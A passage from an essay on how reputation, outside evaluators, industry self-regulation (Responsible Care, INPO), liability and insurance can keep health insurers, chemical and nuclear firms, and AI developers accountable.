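A single grade for each insurer, like the grade cards in restaurant windows, would be easier to read, but Phillip Leslie, who studied the restaurant cards, doubted that it would work for health insurers. He expected a common grade to mean less because some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). He also thought insurers might change their behaviour to improve the grade rather than the care. Separate grades for different kinds of care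 would partly address his concerns, although most people choose a plan before they know which kind they will need.

The government is fixing some of these faults. In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services clarified that insurers may not put the figures where people can't find them by navigating their websites in the ordinary way. A proposed rule would also require the underlying numbers, but not a separate rate for each kind of service.

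A regulator with the power to act on this information can use it even when it is too complicated for shoppers. In 2025 Massachusetts required private insurers to report full counts of requests for each kind of service, and it published an analysis in 2026. It then banned prior authorization for many in-network services, including physical therapy. Patients didn't have to find a web page, compare plans or switch insurers for this to happen.

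### Reviewers who see the records

A consumer group usually sees only what customers see, but it can combine what many customers see, as the volunteers who exposed Instacart's price tests did. An auditor with access to a firm's records can find harms that no customer noticed. If 5 percent of an insurer's refusals are wrong, a random sample of 60 refusal files has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one wrong refusal, even if no patient complained. An evaluator who can test an AI model before its release may find a fault before it harms anyone, so that the delay *T* in the earlier formula never begins.

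A firm may also take more care just because it expects an outside review. In Medicare Advantage, every denial that an insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an outside reviewer. Medicaid plans, which cover people with low incomes, and plans sold on HealthCare.gov have no automatic review. In 2025 insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 percent in Medicaid and 43 percent on HealthCare.gov. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested automatic review could lead Medicare Advantage plans to examine their denials more closely at the first appeal.

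That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the three groups of patients differ in age and health and ask for different treatments. Results also vary widely between insurers under the same rules. UnitedHealth overturned 81 percent of appealed denials in Medicaid, where there is no automatic review, while Kaiser Permanente overturned only 40 percent in Medicare Advantage, where review is automatic.

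Automatic review also doesn't help patients who never appeal, who are the large majority of those denied. The government could send a random sample of unappealed denials to the same reviewers. One percent of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would be 41,000 cases, which would take a lot of doctors' time. But with a much smaller sample, insurers would still know that a denial could be reviewed even if the patient didn't appeal.

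Reviewers can go easy on the firms that pay them. Californian garages that failed more cars in emissions tests lost business, because drivers choose their own inspector. In Los Angeles, the county paid the restaurant inspectors and restaurants could not choose them, but the inspectors still seem to have rounded scores up to 90. Public pay removes one reason for leniency, but inspectors may also sympathize with an owner whose business is at stake. The county responded by sending a second inspector to some restaurants at random.

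Outside evaluators of AI developers face pressure over access as well as money. A developer can decide which evaluators to admit, what they may see and what they may publish. Even an unpaid evaluator may soften its criticism to avoid losing future invitations. METR's reports on Anthropic show that an invited evaluator can be critical, but also that the developer can keep most of the evidence private.

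Developers could reduce this pressure by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the evaluators. They could also give evaluators a contractual right to publish their conclusions and to state what the developer has removed. Developers could reasonably keep details of their models from the public because those details could help rivals or criminals, but this doesn't justify withholding them from an evaluator who has agreed to protect them.

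Outside evaluations also take time. METR's study took about 11 weeks, while in September 2026 OpenAI launched several models within a few weeks. By the time an evaluator finishes, customers may be using a different model. Evaluators can help more by checking how a company tests and monitors all its models than by examining one model at a time.

### The chemical companies and the nuclear operators

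An industry can also try to check itself. In October 1989 the main trade association of American chemical companies created the Responsible Care programme. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent over the 1980s, and polls showed that people blamed chemical companies in general, including for the disaster at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant. Every member had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

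The codes required members to work on certain areas but did not set the results they had to achieve. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning its production or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

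King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 American factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each factory with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members. After joining, members cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly.

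King and Lenox explain how a programme like this can make things worse. If good and bad companies all display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, so *p* falls. A careless company can join for protection and then make less effort. But the programme may also have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies that stayed out. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, and emissions across the whole industry fell by almost half over the decade.

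The members may have been companies that found pollution unusually hard to reduce, so the comparison could have missed a benefit from the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this. Companies join as a whole, so conditions at a company's other plants affect whether it joins without directly changing pollution at the plant in question. They used these differences to compare 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They found no reduction from membership, and in several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and plant size, rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to non-members'. The programme had no outside certification before 2002.

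After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that run American nuclear reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its staff inspect plants, grade them and recommend changes. Much of INPO's influence comes from peer pressure, but it can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a reactor, and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's own insurer. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), NEIL insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set their premiums.

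INPO has used this power. King and Lenox report that it twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

Most observers credit INPO with making reactors safer, but nobody can test this by comparing members with nonmembers, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care, because every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place himself gave the utilities' own staff most of the credit for the industry's improvement.

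### Could AI developers build an INPO?

The table compares the two programmes with the position of the leading American AI developers in late 2026.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | The members themselves | INPO's inspectors | Mostly the developers, with some invited evaluators |
| What a poor performer faces | Offers of help | Peer pressure, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out |
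| Regulator behind the programme | None with a role in it | The NRC, which can close a plant | No agency that licenses and inspects developers as the NRC does reactors |
| Competition between members | Ordinary | Weak, because of government regulation | Intense |
| Insurance | No link | Requires membership | No link |

A handful of developers build the most capable AI models, so each could keep watch on the others, an advantage the chemical companies lacked. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper that draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, argues that voluntary schemes can make good use of the developers' expertise. It makes recommendations for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers.

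In other ways, AI developers look more like the chemical companies. A nuclear operator loses little by showing another how it runs its plant, because they rarely compete for customers. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods could lose its lead. An AI version of INPO would therefore need its own inspectors, with strict rules about whom they could work for next.

An industry group would also need someone to punish members who ignored it. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors may agree to impose on one another. INPO largely avoids this problem because the NRC and NEIL impose the penalties. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates industry self-regulation as the weakest of four ways to govern companies that run AI models for others, partly because three of the methods it considers need a trusted outside verifier. But it adds that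 an industry group with independent auditors or accredited laboratories could do better.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join even INPO. New AI developers appear more often than new reactor companies, and many are abroad or publish models that anyone can download. A club of the leading American companies could check its own members but miss the companies most likely to cut corners.

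### Charging for harm that customers never notice

Legal liability makes a firm pay its victims, whether or not they are its customers. Suppose that in each period of cheating, a victim proves the harm in court with probability *q*, and the firm then pays *L*. Honesty pays if

*c* ≤ *δ·p·s·m* / (1 − *δ*) + *q·L*.

The first term on the right is the earlier threshold. The new term does not depend on *p* or *s*, so it can keep a firm honest even if no customer finds out or cares.

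Whether liability deters a firm depends on *q*, the chance that victims win in court. Take a firm that gains $1 million a year from a practice that costs other people $5 million. If victims always won and the firm repaid the full harm, it would stop. If they win one year in ten, the firm expects to pay $500,000 a year and still profits by continuing. To make the firm stop, the court would have to award more than $10 million, twice the harm. American antitrust law triples victims' damages, but the renters who sued RealPage and their landlords settled for roughly 4 percent of the overcharge that Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies. In the 2011 laboratory market, liability worked far better than reputation partly because the experimenters set *q* to 1.

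A victim has to learn that someone harmed her and then show who did it. Nuclear law makes the second step easier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains that this law channels liability to the plant's operator, so people harmed by an accident don't have to work out which company was at fault. A law on AI could do something similar for a job applicant whom a ranking tool treats unfairly. She could sue the employer, which could then recover the money from the company that sold it the tool, and that company could recover it from the developer. Each firm would have reason to ask its supplier for proof that the product was fair.

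The first step, noticing the harm, is still hard. Instruments can detect a radiation leak, but an applicant who never gets an interview doesn't know whether the reason was the software or a stronger rival. If the law required employers to keep records of how the tool ranked everyone, a regulator or a court could look for a pattern. A lawsuit can also raise *p* by forcing a company to hand over documents, as the families suing UnitedHealth have found, although the public may wait years to see them.

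Courts also notice some mistakes more easily than others, which may be why the chatbot in the Chinese hospital experiment hedged on antibiotics but recommended tests freely. Liability, like reputation, tends to encourage caution that the patient can see.

The damages a company can be made to pay are also limited. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from civilian nuclear power, notes that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for American nuclear accidents at the most insurance the industry can buy. Defenders of the cap argue that without one, few companies would build reactors and no insurer would cover them. But the cap leaves victims or taxpayers to pay the rest of the cost of a very large accident. Even without a cap, a company could not pay more than it is worth. *Catastrophic Liability* also accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe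 can seem less clear than those of a reactor meltdown, which makes it harder for a court to decide what precautions a developer should have taken.

### What an insurer needs to see

Insurance can turn a distant and unlikely loss into a yearly bill. Suppose a company runs a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost it $1 billion. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, but a manager who plans to leave in three years may ignore that risk. An insurer would charge at least $1 million a year. If a safeguard halved the risk and the insurer cut the premium to match, the company would save $500,000 in the first year, and even an impatient manager would buy the safeguard if it cost less than that.

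Insurance encourages safeguards only if the insurer can see them. Otherwise the premium is the same with or without them, and insurance makes the company less careful because the insurer pays for accidents. The insurer must therefore inspect, and inspections are expensive. NEIL has an unusual advantage because INPO already inspects every plant.

American reactor owners also share one another's losses, and the blogger Devanney argues that this is why INPO is effective. He says the owners realised after Three Mile Island that the Price-Anderson Act had made them one another's insurers. If an accident at any plant would cost every owner $100 million, a badly run plant with a 1 percent chance of an accident each year would cost each of the other owners an average of $1 million a year, which gives them good reason to pay for an inspector. Devanney is a strong critic of the NRC and may give the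 agency too little credit, but shared losses would explain why competitors accepted such intrusive inspections.

AI developers could set up a similar pool. Each would pay when a rival had an accident, even if customers blamed only the rival or left it for a competitor. Developers would therefore have reason to police one another whether or not the public could tell them apart. A developer that thought itself safer than the rest would object to paying for their mistakes, so the pool would have to charge riskier members more, which would require inspectors all members trusted.

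So far, several insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. Governments could make cover compulsory, but insurers set prices mainly from past claims, and AI has not yet caused the kind of disaster that developers' safety policies are meant to prevent. Premiums for that risk would be little better than guesses. Insurers could price ordinary failures, such as an AI agent paying a false invoice or a chatbot leaking a customer's records, much sooner because those claims are frequent enough to reveal which companies are careless.
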